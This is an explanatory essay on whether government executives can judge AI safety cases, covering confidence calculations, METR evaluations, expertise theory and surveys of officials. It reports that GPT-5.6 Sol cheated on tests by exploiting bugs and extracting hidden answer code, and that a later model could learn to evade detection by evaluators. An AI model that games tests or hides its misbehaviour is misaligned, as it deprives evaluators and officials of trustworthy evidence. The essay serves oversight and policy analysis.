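# Technical literacy among government executives who must act on AI risk information

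## Who reads a safety case and who decides

Technical literacy in government is officials' ability to understand and judge technical evidence. The officials who matter most for AI risk are executives, meaning ministers and the heads of agencies and regulators, who have the authority to allow a system, restrict it or respond when it causes harm. Their hardest decisions concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers know far more about these models than outsiders do, so an executive judging whether a model is safe to release depends on what the developer writes down and on specialists who can check part of it.

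In a safety case, a developer argues step by step from evidence that its system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had traditionally meant following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to think about the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the company has to explain why its system is safe enough, and the system is presumed unsafe until that explanation is convincing.

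*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a slightly different definition, taken from a Ministry of Defence standard, in which the argument must amount to a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". Whether a case is comprehensible depends on who reads it, and safety cases have at least two kinds of reader, with very different training.

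### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they sketch each part for an imaginary AI model.

The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The scope also allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. The developer must write a new case once the model improves beyond that.

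A safety case's objectives define "safe enough". Here, the risk is unacceptable if the model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year.

The arguments connect the evidence to the objective. The sketch relies on an "inability argument", that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, each that the model stays below a particular red line of dangerous capability. If all the smaller claims are true, the objective should be met.

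Evidence consists of observable facts that bear on those claims. One example is an evaluation report that includes the method, results and script, so that others can rerun the tests. Another is a report by outside red-teamers, specialists who look for failures.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows how a safety case differs from a folder of test results or a checklist of good practice. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the results give sufficient reason to believe that the system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be good enough for a real model.

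### Writer, reviewer, decision-maker

Typically, the developer writes a safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines the case before it goes to a decision-maker, perhaps the company's board or a regulator. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for AISI by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, shows the process as a loop in which either the red team or the decision-maker can reject the case and return it to the writer with comments. On this model, an executive sees only cases that a specialist has already approved.

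Sometimes one body both approves the safety case and grants the licence, as a nuclear regulator does. But even within the regulator, the specialist who reruns a test need not be the person who signs off, and the two may differ in what they can judge for themselves.

The technical reviewer examines the argument and the evidence before the executive decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says reviewers should ask whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether the smaller claims together show that the objective is met, and how strongly the evidence supports them. They should also reproduce some of the tests. If the developer has chosen its own risk threshold, the reviewer has to judge that choice as well.

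The executive reads the same document to decide whether to release a model or let it continue to run. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treats this reader as a separate audience from safety engineers and auditors. It assumes that a rational decision-maker lists the available actions and their possible consequences, puts a value on each consequence, estimates how probable each one is under each action, and picks the action with the greatest expected benefit. A safety case helps the executive assess the risks, but it doesn't cover what the public would gain from the model or how to weigh those gains against the risks. An executive could therefore accept all the findings of a reviewer who judged the argument sound and still reasonably refuse approval.

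*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a follow-up by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways decision-makers can rely on part of a safety case. With "direct grasp", they can reconstruct and defend that part themselves. With "warranted deference", they cannot, but they know what role it plays in the case and have defensible grounds to trust the people who produced it. The method requires them to list what they do not grasp and check whether the decision depends on each item. A minister can safely remain unaware of how a test works internally if only the result matters. If the decision depends on an assumption that the minister only half understands, the minister must clear it up, defer to someone for a stated reason, or not decide.

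This standard is more realistic than asking ministers to become engineers, though nobody yet knows whether it works. The paper applies its method to a fictional robotics company and to the argument of a book on AI catastrophe. It also proposes tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody had taken them when it was written.

### The chance of harm and confidence in the argument

The summary of a safety case can include both the chance that the system causes harm and confidence, the degree of belief that the argument supports its claim. It is easy to confuse these two probabilities.

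Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. In the past, one in twenty of the forecaster's predictions of sun was wrong. If that record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can add "I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes the forecasting and the reasoning behind it, not what the forecast predicts, so the forecaster could attach the same confidence to a forecast of a 30% chance of rain.

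In a safety case, the top-level claim takes the place of the forecast. The example in the 2025 paper is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The paper expresses the relation as

P(deployed system is safe) = f(P(claim), P(confidence))

where P(claim) is the probability of safety stated in the claim and P(confidence) is the confidence in the argument for it. The formula is only schematic, since the authors do not specify the function f. It does bring out a choice that developers have. A developer can claim that the system poses no cyber risk at all, which sets P(claim) at 1, and accept that the argument for so strong a claim will probably command less confidence. Or the developer can claim only that the chance of damage above a certain sum is no more than a certain percentage, and defend that with more confidence. An executive who compares two models by their top-level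 claims alone may therefore prefer the one with the weaker support.

Confidence also falls quickly as an argument grows. The paper applies Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building a safety case and assessing confidence in it. One fragment of the cyber case had seven components, all of which had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. In another calculation, which used invented inputs, confidence in one branch of the argument was 17%.

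If a summary page reports 17% confidence in a safety claim, the argument as it stands gives little reason to believe the claim. An executive might misread this as an 83% chance of an attack, but the system could still turn out to be harmless. The opposite mistake, reading 95% confidence as a 5% chance of disaster, is probably more tempting. The remaining 5% is doubt about whether the argument holds up, and the figure doesn't measure how bad things would be if it did not. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such figures are more useful for comparing versions of a case than as absolute values to be trusted.

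Executives in older industries have some protection from this problem. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much rigour each level of risk requires, so an executive can ask whether the company met the standard. In 2025, as the paper noted, frontier AI had no such standard, and developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

### The original claim about executives

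Discussion of executives' technical literacy in connection with safety cases started from a short passage in the same paper. Barrett and colleagues wrote that executive-level decision-makers in government, unlike technical reviewers, do not necessarily have the expertise to understand technical information, and that communication must therefore cater to this "skills gap". The literacy gap is the difference between what executives and technical reviewers can judge for themselves from the same evidence.

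The claim is modest, since "not necessarily" allows for a minister with a doctorate in computer science. The sources cited for the gap mostly cover the staffing of public bodies, not what their leaders understand. The paper's summary also notes that executives in general, including those at AI companies, may have a limited technical background, though executives at AI companies can at least question the people who built the model.

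Opinions differ somewhat on how far a safety case itself narrows the gap. Buhl and colleagues argue that an explicit argument helps decision-makers who do not know the system well, because it explains why each piece of evidence matters. They also concede that safety cases may be long and technical. An explicit argument helps only decision-makers who can follow it or who have an adviser who can.

Executives who cannot check a safety case themselves depend on advisers who can. Buhl and colleagues warn that regulators may struggle to attract enough expertise, and that without a capable review body, errors and confirmation bias can seriously affect safety cases. They advise decision-makers not to rely heavily on safety cases until reviewers have the capacity to examine them. Plainer wording would help an executive understand a safety case's claims, but those claims would remain unchecked if the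 reviewer could not assess the argument either.

### What executives receive in 2026

Government executives today mostly receive briefings, evaluators' reports and developers' model reports, and seldom a full safety case. The evidence is consistent but indirect, because it comes from what developers and researchers say about who gets such documents rather than from ministers' own papers.

Part of the reason is that full safety cases barely exist. In their AISI post, Buhl and colleagues judged that nobody could yet write a full and correct one for frontier AI. They thought safety cases were most useful for decisions inside companies and saw sharing them with third parties as something for the future. By August 2026 the position had not changed much. In the follow-up paper, Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently make safety cases available to customers who want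 to build on their models. They had one partial case to work with, an exception provided by Google DeepMind, which covered the risk that a model schemes against its operators.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The intended readers were OpenAI's own staff. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 explained that someone from another team writes a dissenting report, the training team answers it, and senior leaders then review the case, each with a veto. Internal oversight bodies and auditors also get access. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans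 to make training AI models safer* added that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, the decision most likely to reach a minister.

Safety cases had been an aspiration, but by November OpenAI had introduced them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The paper names an internal advisory group and a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation as the reviewers.

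Governments and the public can more readily get model reports. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a second-hand summary, the company publishes "Safety and Security Model Reports" and reconsiders at least every six months whether those on its most capable models need updating. Such reports can hold much of the evidence that a safety case would. Buhl and colleagues observed that the system cards developers release with new models arguably already contain an inability argument, but only implicitly. The executive therefore gets the test results but has to rely on someone else to explain why they justify believing the model is safe, which is the part a reader without technical training is least able to supply.

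In early December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. They did not specify how anyone would enforce this or what part governments might play.

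## What a technical reviewer can check and an executive cannot

The 17% confidence figure for the cyber case came from one small fragment of the argument. A technical reviewer who has the fragment can question it in seven places, but an executive who has only the 17% figure cannot tell which part is weak or whether the calculation suited the argument.

The fragment deals with new types of cyberattack. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the developer plans to spot them after release. It claims it can detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the model goes offline within one day once the case no longer holds.

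One, five and one add up to seven only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues state this assumption separately so that reviewers can challenge it. Each of the smaller claims also depends on an assumption about its evidence. For instance, the developer's successful test of its shutdown procedure counts only if the test resembled a real emergency.

That makes seven elements. Barrett and colleagues gave each one an invented rating to show how the method works. The doubt in each element is 1 minus the confidence in it.

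| Element | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Assumption behind that evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Evidence that staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Assumption behind that evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Evidence that the model goes offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Assumption that the shutdown test resembled real conditions | 0.7 | 0.3 |
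| Assumption that the steps follow each other without delay | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the ratings. The product method multiplies them:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, which gives the lowest confidence that the ratings allow. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the result is −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0 because a probability cannot be negative. A lower bound of 0 means that these ratings do not guarantee any confidence in the claim, not that the claim is false.

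### Why the total can mislead

Multiplying gives the right answer only if the elements are independent, meaning that whether one holds does not change the chance that the others do. Barrett and colleagues admit that this is doubtful, because the same budget, team and research may serve the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. A budget cut could then weaken all three, and a good team could make all three work. If the elements tend to hold or fail together, the true figure is higher than 0.17 and could be as high as 0.6, the rating of the weakest element.

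Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts, but it is not needed. By Boole's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that at least one element fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however the elements are related. A reviewer can therefore trust the lower bound without checking whether the elements are independent. This is little help in this fragment, because the bound is 0.

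The two methods nearly agree at high confidence. For 95% confidence overall, each element needs 99.27% under the product method and 99.29% under the sum of doubts, both of which round to 99.3%. In a case with 500 independent elements, 99.3% confidence in each would leave only about 3% confidence in the whole.

This arithmetic gives more thorough developers lower totals. If the developer in the example had not mentioned that the steps must follow each other without delay, the product would have been 0.22 instead of 0.17. Leaving out all four assumptions would have raised it to 0.43, although the model and the monitoring would be the same. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough cases tend to score lower. Bloomfield and Rushby let the assessor adjust the figure by hand to give credit for smaller, better-justified steps, but the total then depends on the assessor's judgement. An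 executive who compares two totals may well prefer the developer whose case is less thorough.

The total on a summary page also doesn't show whether any doubts remain unresolved. In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if it proved right, and the fragment has two. One is that attackers have launched novel attacks without AI that stayed undetected for many weeks. The other is that staff have failed to follow shutdown procedures because decision-makers were under pressure to keep a system running. Refuting the first would raise the confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it to 0.20. But until the developer resolves both, the claim and everything above it count as unsupported under the method, and their percentages as meaningless.

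A reviewer can also ask how much the evidence changed the estimated probability of a claim. One simple measure is P(C|E) − P(C), where P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence and P(C|E) is the probability after it. A rating of 0.9 after a test is a small change if the assessor would have given the claim 0.88 beforehand, and a large one if the assessor would have given it 0.5. An executive who sees only the 0.9 cannot tell how much the test contributed.

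Some faults are in the argument rather than the numbers. The fragment expands a template in which evidence directly supported the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack". Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, objected that the template lacked an argument for why the evidence justified the claim. Barrett and colleagues supply some of the missing steps but do not present the result as a strong argument, noting, for example, that it considers only financial harm. A specialist who knows what a complete argument looks like can notice such a gap. This is much harder for an executive, because nothing on the page marks where the missing argument should be.

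### One model, three time horizons

The ratings in the cyber fragment were invented, but the same difficulty arises with real measurements. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The figure does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explained, though a newcomer could easily read it that way.

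GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The time horizon depends heavily on how the evaluators score such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
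|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But the model might have been able to do it without cheating, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming either that the model can do the task or that it can't, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

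If a minister restricted any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would escape the restriction under METR's usual rule but not under the other two. The choice of rule also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while counting the cheating as success would have put it far ahead.

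METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but an executive who thought it was based on the time horizon would misunderstand the evidence and miss that some of it came from the company whose model was under review.

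### How practitioners gain confidence

Professionals who build and review safety cases mostly do not rely on a total. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* Assurance cases include safety cases as well as cases for other qualities, such as security. The participants had worked on assurance cases for an average of 16 years, in industries including cars, defence, aviation and rail.

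All 19 participants used some form of review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve used defeaters and nine used checklists. Five described a stricter kind of review, in which the reviewer checks at each step of the argument whether the premises support the conclusion. One participant's organisation had already written several safety cases for its product when it first tried looking for defeaters. It found about 25 problems it had missed, and about 12 of them had no easy fix.

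Numerical methods were much less popular. Thirteen participants viewed them negatively and one positively. Only two had used one on a real system. Some thought that experts could not reliably turn their judgement into a number, and ten said the result was hard to interpret. It may be unclear, for example, whether a score of 0.82 is high enough to deploy a system, or whether 0.87 would be. Nine mentioned that the assessments are subjective. In the cyber fragment, a reviewer who rated every element 0.05 higher than Barrett and colleagues did would get 0.27, and one who rated every element 0.05 lower would get 0.11, so small differences of opinion can more than double the total.

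Some participants also worried that readers unfamiliar with assurance cases, such as the executive, would trust an unreliable figure because people rightly trust numbers in other branches of engineering. Without a number, these readers would have to look for other grounds for confidence. Research gives this caution some support. Diemert and colleagues cite work by Graydon and Holloway, who tried to reproduce the published examples for several methods of calculating such figures and either had little success or found the results implausible.

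The sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, and 13 of the 19 participants were in North America. The interviews did not focus on frontier AI, and they cannot show how common these views are. But the participants were experienced, and very little of the work they described involved calculation. They also seem to use the results more for communication than for decisions. Fourteen had used them to inform others with an interest in the system, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy.

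### Choosing whom to believe

An executive who cannot check the argument has to decide which specialists to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a novice faced with two experts who disagree. Some of their statements are "esoteric", meaning that only a specialist can tell whether they are true. Goldman argues that the novice can still have good reasons to prefer one expert, and he describes five sources of evidence: the arguments the two experts make, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the two experts' competence (including their qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

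Goldman thinks a novice who cannot fully follow two experts' arguments can still notice when one answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them. This evidence is indirect and can mislead, because some people are better at debating. He thinks track records may be the novice's best guide. A novice cannot check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but on the day anybody can see whether it was right.

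In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish "contributory" expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from "interactional" expertise, the ability to talk about it competently with those who do. Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and could discuss their field fluently without being able to do the physics. People acquire interactional expertise through long contact with specialists. Reading is not enough, even reading the original papers, because an outsider cannot tell which papers the field takes seriously.

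By this standard, neither a briefing nor a short course will give a minister interactional expertise in AI evaluation. A minister's permanent adviser could acquire it, as could the head of a specialist regulator who spends years with evaluators. Collins and Evans also describe "referred" expertise, which people carry over from one field to another. Somebody who has run a nuclear regulator may not know how a language model works, but should know how a company behaves when its evidence is weak. That experience helps in judging people and organisations, but is less reliable for judging whether a particular test measures what its designers intended.

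Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, suggests why an executive may not feel the need for these checks. It describes a "certainty trough", a dip in the graph of perceived uncertainty against distance from the technical work. People who produce the knowledge see its uncertainties up close. Outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology also see uncertainty, for different reasons. Between these groups are people who are committed to a programme and use its knowledge but do not produce it, and they are the least uncertain.

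Many executives are in that position, because they receive a result after others have dropped the caveats and have a policy that depends on it. The evaluators who measured GPT-5.6 Sol disowned their own figures, and the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed distrusted numbers that they expected outsiders to believe. Both cases fit MacKenzie's account, but neither tests it, because nobody compared these specialists with the officials who used their work. MacKenzie sketched the trough from a historical case, and AI complicates it because a developer both produces the knowledge and is committed to the programme, so closeness to the work does not guarantee candour.

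### What an executive can judge

Interests are the easiest of Goldman's tests to apply, because contracts and disclosure notes are usually in plain English. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note disclosing that the evaluators worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. The evaluators say they understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change any conclusions because of it. They also say that OpenAI could legally have stopped them from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An executive can weigh these disclosures, or ask for a second evaluation on different terms, without knowing machine learning.

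A track record is harder to find, because evaluators of frontier AI have had only a few years to build one and the most serious predictions are the hardest to check. If a developer claims that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million, an executive can learn almost nothing about whether the claim was right from a decade without a catastrophe. Predictions about smaller events would be more useful. Before a system's release, a regulator could ask reviewers to list the kinds of misuse or failure they expect in the first six months, then compare the list with what happens.

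The value of agreement depends on who agrees. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers repeat whatever he says: a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. A formula that Barrett and colleagues take from Bloomfield and Rushby, for the value of a second piece of evidence, makes the same point:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Let C be the claim that the system is safe enough, E₁ the first reviewer's approval and E₂ the second's. The left side is the factor by which the second approval raises confidence in C. If the second reviewer always copies the first, both probabilities on the right are 1, so the factor is 1 and confidence does not change. Now suppose confidence after the first review is 0.6, and the second reviewer judges independently, approving 90% of sound cases and 30% of unsound ones. The chance of a second approval is then 0.6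 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The factor is 0.9/0.66, or about 1.36, which raises confidence from 0.6 to about 0.82.

An executive will rarely have these percentages, but can often tell whether the second reviewer was free to disagree. Barrett and colleagues say for this reason that agreement should come from reviewers with diverse incentives. In their own experiment, they had no access to human experts, so they had language models play the panel that estimated probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

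Executives can also check whether anyone has answered each stated doubt, who did, and whether the person who raised it accepted the answer, though they may not be able to judge how good the answer is. A sentencing statement, the reviewer's signed judgement on a safety case, can record this. Executives do need to know how to read such a record. Some practitioners in the study by Diemert and colleagues feared that leaving resolved defeaters (doubts that have been answered) in a case would invite undue criticism from readers who did not know the technique. To someone used to polished briefings, a case that lists 30 doubts and answers them all may look weaker than one that lists none, though it is probably stronger.

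The executive is the better judge of some doubts. The second defeater in the cyber fragment was that pressure on decision-makmight keep a dangerous system online. A machine learning specialist has no special insight into that, but a minister knows how a cabinet reacts when a popular service is about to close, and a regulator knows how often companies have persuaded it to drop an order. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. Judging whether that authority would resist pressure takes political experience more than technical skill.

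### The limits of technical review

All of this assumes that the reviewers know enough to be trusted, and evaluators have been frank in 2026 about how little their tests can establish. In its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, with access over ten business days. METR wanted to know whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify that the company had complied with any threshold in its own policies, or assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text. An official who heard only that METR had evaluated the model might assume that the evaluation covered much more.

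By November, the evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

More tasks and more time would help measure capability, but they would not solve a problem METR described in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and OpenAI detected them and told METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to rule this out with the usual pre-release tests, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

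A cleaner report could mean either of two things, and evaluators with ordinary access cannot find out which. They know this, but an executive would naturally read the report as good news. The literacy gap here is narrower than it looks, because the reviewer's advantage is mostly knowing what the test leaves open. Sharing that knowledge with an executive is still useful, because the result alone gives them no reason to ask for more access, delay a release or attach conditions to it.

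Reviewers can also fail for reasons other than measurement. One of the participants Diemert and colleagues interviewed thought the profession relied too heavily on peer review, and nine were unsure how to gain confidence in the methods for assessing confidence. The researchers also point to severe accidents in which confirmation bias in the safety argument contributed. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

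Feakins and colleagues think part of the problem comes from reviewing AI systems too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it passed a test. They want developers to collect evidence from the first design choices until the system's retirement, including from testing before release. This would give reviewers more to examine than ten days of access allows. Executives could also ask any developer, without technical help, when the reviewers first got access and what the developer had already decided by then.

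## What surveys and audits show about officials' knowledge

An executive can ask when the reviewers got access without any technical training, but has to know that the question matters. The published figures give little idea of how many executives know this. Most are counts of specialists in government or officials' reports of their own AI use, and neither measures whether a minister can judge a safety case.

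### The evidence behind the original claim

Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the skills gap had been "mentioned" in the US, the UK, Germany and other EU countries. "Mentioned" is a fair word, since their sources are mostly about staffing. One is a 2024 position paper by Anka Reuel, Lisa Soder and others, whose title calls for technical research and talent in AI governance.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes the related problem that policymakers often have too little information to see when they should intervene. Even a minister with a doctorate in computer science cannot interpret test results that a developer has not released. But releasing more information helps only people who can use it. The UKRI TAS Hub, a British university programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, reported in 2023 that some ways of explaining an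 AI system can make people perform worse when their expertise varies.

The American source, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), is about agencies. It examines whether governments could make developers disclose information, register their systems, obtain licences or submit to audits, and concludes that agencies have too few technical staff to enforce such rules easily. It also cites Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission on AI and told a congressional hearing that the government's acute need was for technical talent. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues write that "you can't regulate what you don't understand", but "you" here means a whole agency, which can understand a model through its staff even if its head does not. The full article is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024).

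Guha and colleagues point out that if only a few private companies know about the risks of AI, legislators have to learn about them from the industry. The number of organisations lobbying on AI in the US rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. An official could therefore be well informed about AI and still have heard mostly the industry's side.

For the UK, Barrett and colleagues rely on evidence from the UKRI TAS Hub, which had held a workshop for regulators. Krook, Williams and colleagues (2023) sent this evidence to a House of Lords committee for its *AI large language models inquiry*. In its response to a government consultation that year, the Hub dated the workshop to 22 May 2023 and mentioned the shortage in one sentence, reporting that regulators said they did not have enough technical experts on AI. It did not give the number of regulators who attended or their seniority. Joshua Krook,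 the first author of both submissions, is also an author of the 2025 paper, so the three documents do not independently confirm one another. Regulators know their own vacancies, but they also have a reason to stress them when asking for money.

The best-known statistic, from Stanford University's annual AI Index, is that fewer than 1% of people who complete a doctorate in AI in the US go to work for the government. Guha and colleagues cited it in November 2023, so it describes the job market of several years ago. They attribute it to higher private-sector salaries, which is plausible, but the percentage alone is not enough to tell how much is due to pay and how much to a lack of suitable government posts.

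The figure also leaves out much of the government's expertise, since an agency can employ engineers without doctorates, borrow academics or retrain its own specialists. Nor does a share of new graduates show how many experts already work in government or how many it needs. If 1,000 people graduated in a year and 1% joined the government, the ten new experts could transform a small testing team but would make little difference across dozens of agencies. Ministers and agency heads seldom come straight from a doctorate, so the figure provides almost no information about them.

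The citations therefore suggest only that governments have been short of people who can review a safety case, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Barrett and colleagues draw. This shortage matters a great deal to executives who have to defer to reviewers, but it is a different problem from executives' own lack of understanding. Hiring more specialists might even widen the literacy gap between reviewers and executives, because only the reviewers would be able to judge more than before. Decisions could still improve, provided executives had good reason to trust the new staff and listened to them.

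### What officials report about themselves

Newer surveys ask officials directly. The largest of them, by its publisher's account, is the AI Readiness Check by Apolitical (2026), a learning network for public servants. Nearly 5,000 public servants around the world completed it in 2025. Apolitical published these headline results in January 2026:

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
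| Public servants | They use generative AI tools | 76% |
| Leaders | Their organisation runs AI pilots or plans to within 12 months | 70% |
| Leaders | Their organisation has a plan for procuring AI | 41% |
| Leaders | Their organisation is preparing its data for use in AI | 36% |
| "Implementers", who design and deliver AI in government | They are familiar with frameworks for ethical AI | 26% |

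All three results for leaders are about their organisations. A leader can know that a department has a procurement plan without being able to tell whether it requires the right evidence from suppliers. The only result about knowledge comes from implementers, who rated themselves. Someone who has skimmed a framework may tick "familiar" more readily than someone who has worked with one for years and knows its gaps.

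The size of the sample does not settle how far the results apply to other officials. If Apolitical had picked 5,000 public servants at random, the margin of error on the 76% would be small:

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 5,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

But the formula assumes random selection, and people who choose to check their AI skills are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The true share of public servants who use generative AI may well be lower than 76%. The same bias would make the 26% more worrying, because implementers who did not take part are probably even less familiar with ethical frameworks.

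Using a chatbot is also a different skill from judging evidence about one. Officials who use a model every day learn that it makes mistakes and that its answers depend on how they word a request. This experience may make them suspicious of a claim that a model never fails. It does not prepare them to judge whether a skilled attacker could use the model to break into a power company, because ordinary users hardly ever see the rare events and determined misuse that safety cases often concern. A year of trouble-free use could even make an executive too confident.

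Officials seem to be interested mostly in using AI tools. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI curiosity and climate change*, for Civil Service World, that practical sessions on AI drew the strongest response at Apolitical's regular events. The network's most successful article was a guide to getting better results from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Overworked people would be expected to want this kind of help, and these preferences are weak evidence of whether they would welcome training in how to question an evaluation.

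Dunton also reported a survey that asked which attribute was most critical for career progression in public service. Leadership and people skills came first, chosen by 35% of respondents, followed by strategic thinking and foresight (21%), effective communication (19%), and confidence with digital technology, data and AI (12%). Respondents could choose only one attribute, so some who put leadership first may also have thought AI skills essential. But the ranking suggests that officials see little career advantage in technical knowledge, which matters if a government expects its future agency heads to acquire it voluntarily.

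### What a direct test would look like

Testing knowledge requires questions with right and wrong answers. The Royal Statistical Society asked British MPs one such question, about probability, and later repeated it. Questions like this test numeracy without relying on people to rate their own ability. However, MPs are legislators, and most will never have to approve an AI system.

Executives also need more than numeracy. Barrett and colleagues argued in 2025 that the product and sum-of-doubts methods use only basic arithmetic, so non-technical decision-makers could understand them and check them by hand, but they did not test this. Many ministers could probably multiply seven numbers with a calculator, but it is much less certain that they would know what the answer meant, because experienced practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that such results were hard to interpret. A good test would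 mark the calculation and the interpretation separately.

In their 2026 follow-up, Barrett and colleagues propose something closer to a test of judgement. The decision-maker writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", which is like a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to make a particular decision, and has to support that claim with evidence. The statement covers the decision, the reasons for framing it that way, the system and its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. For each of these four subjects, the decision-maker has to show an ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, which makes 20 combinations.

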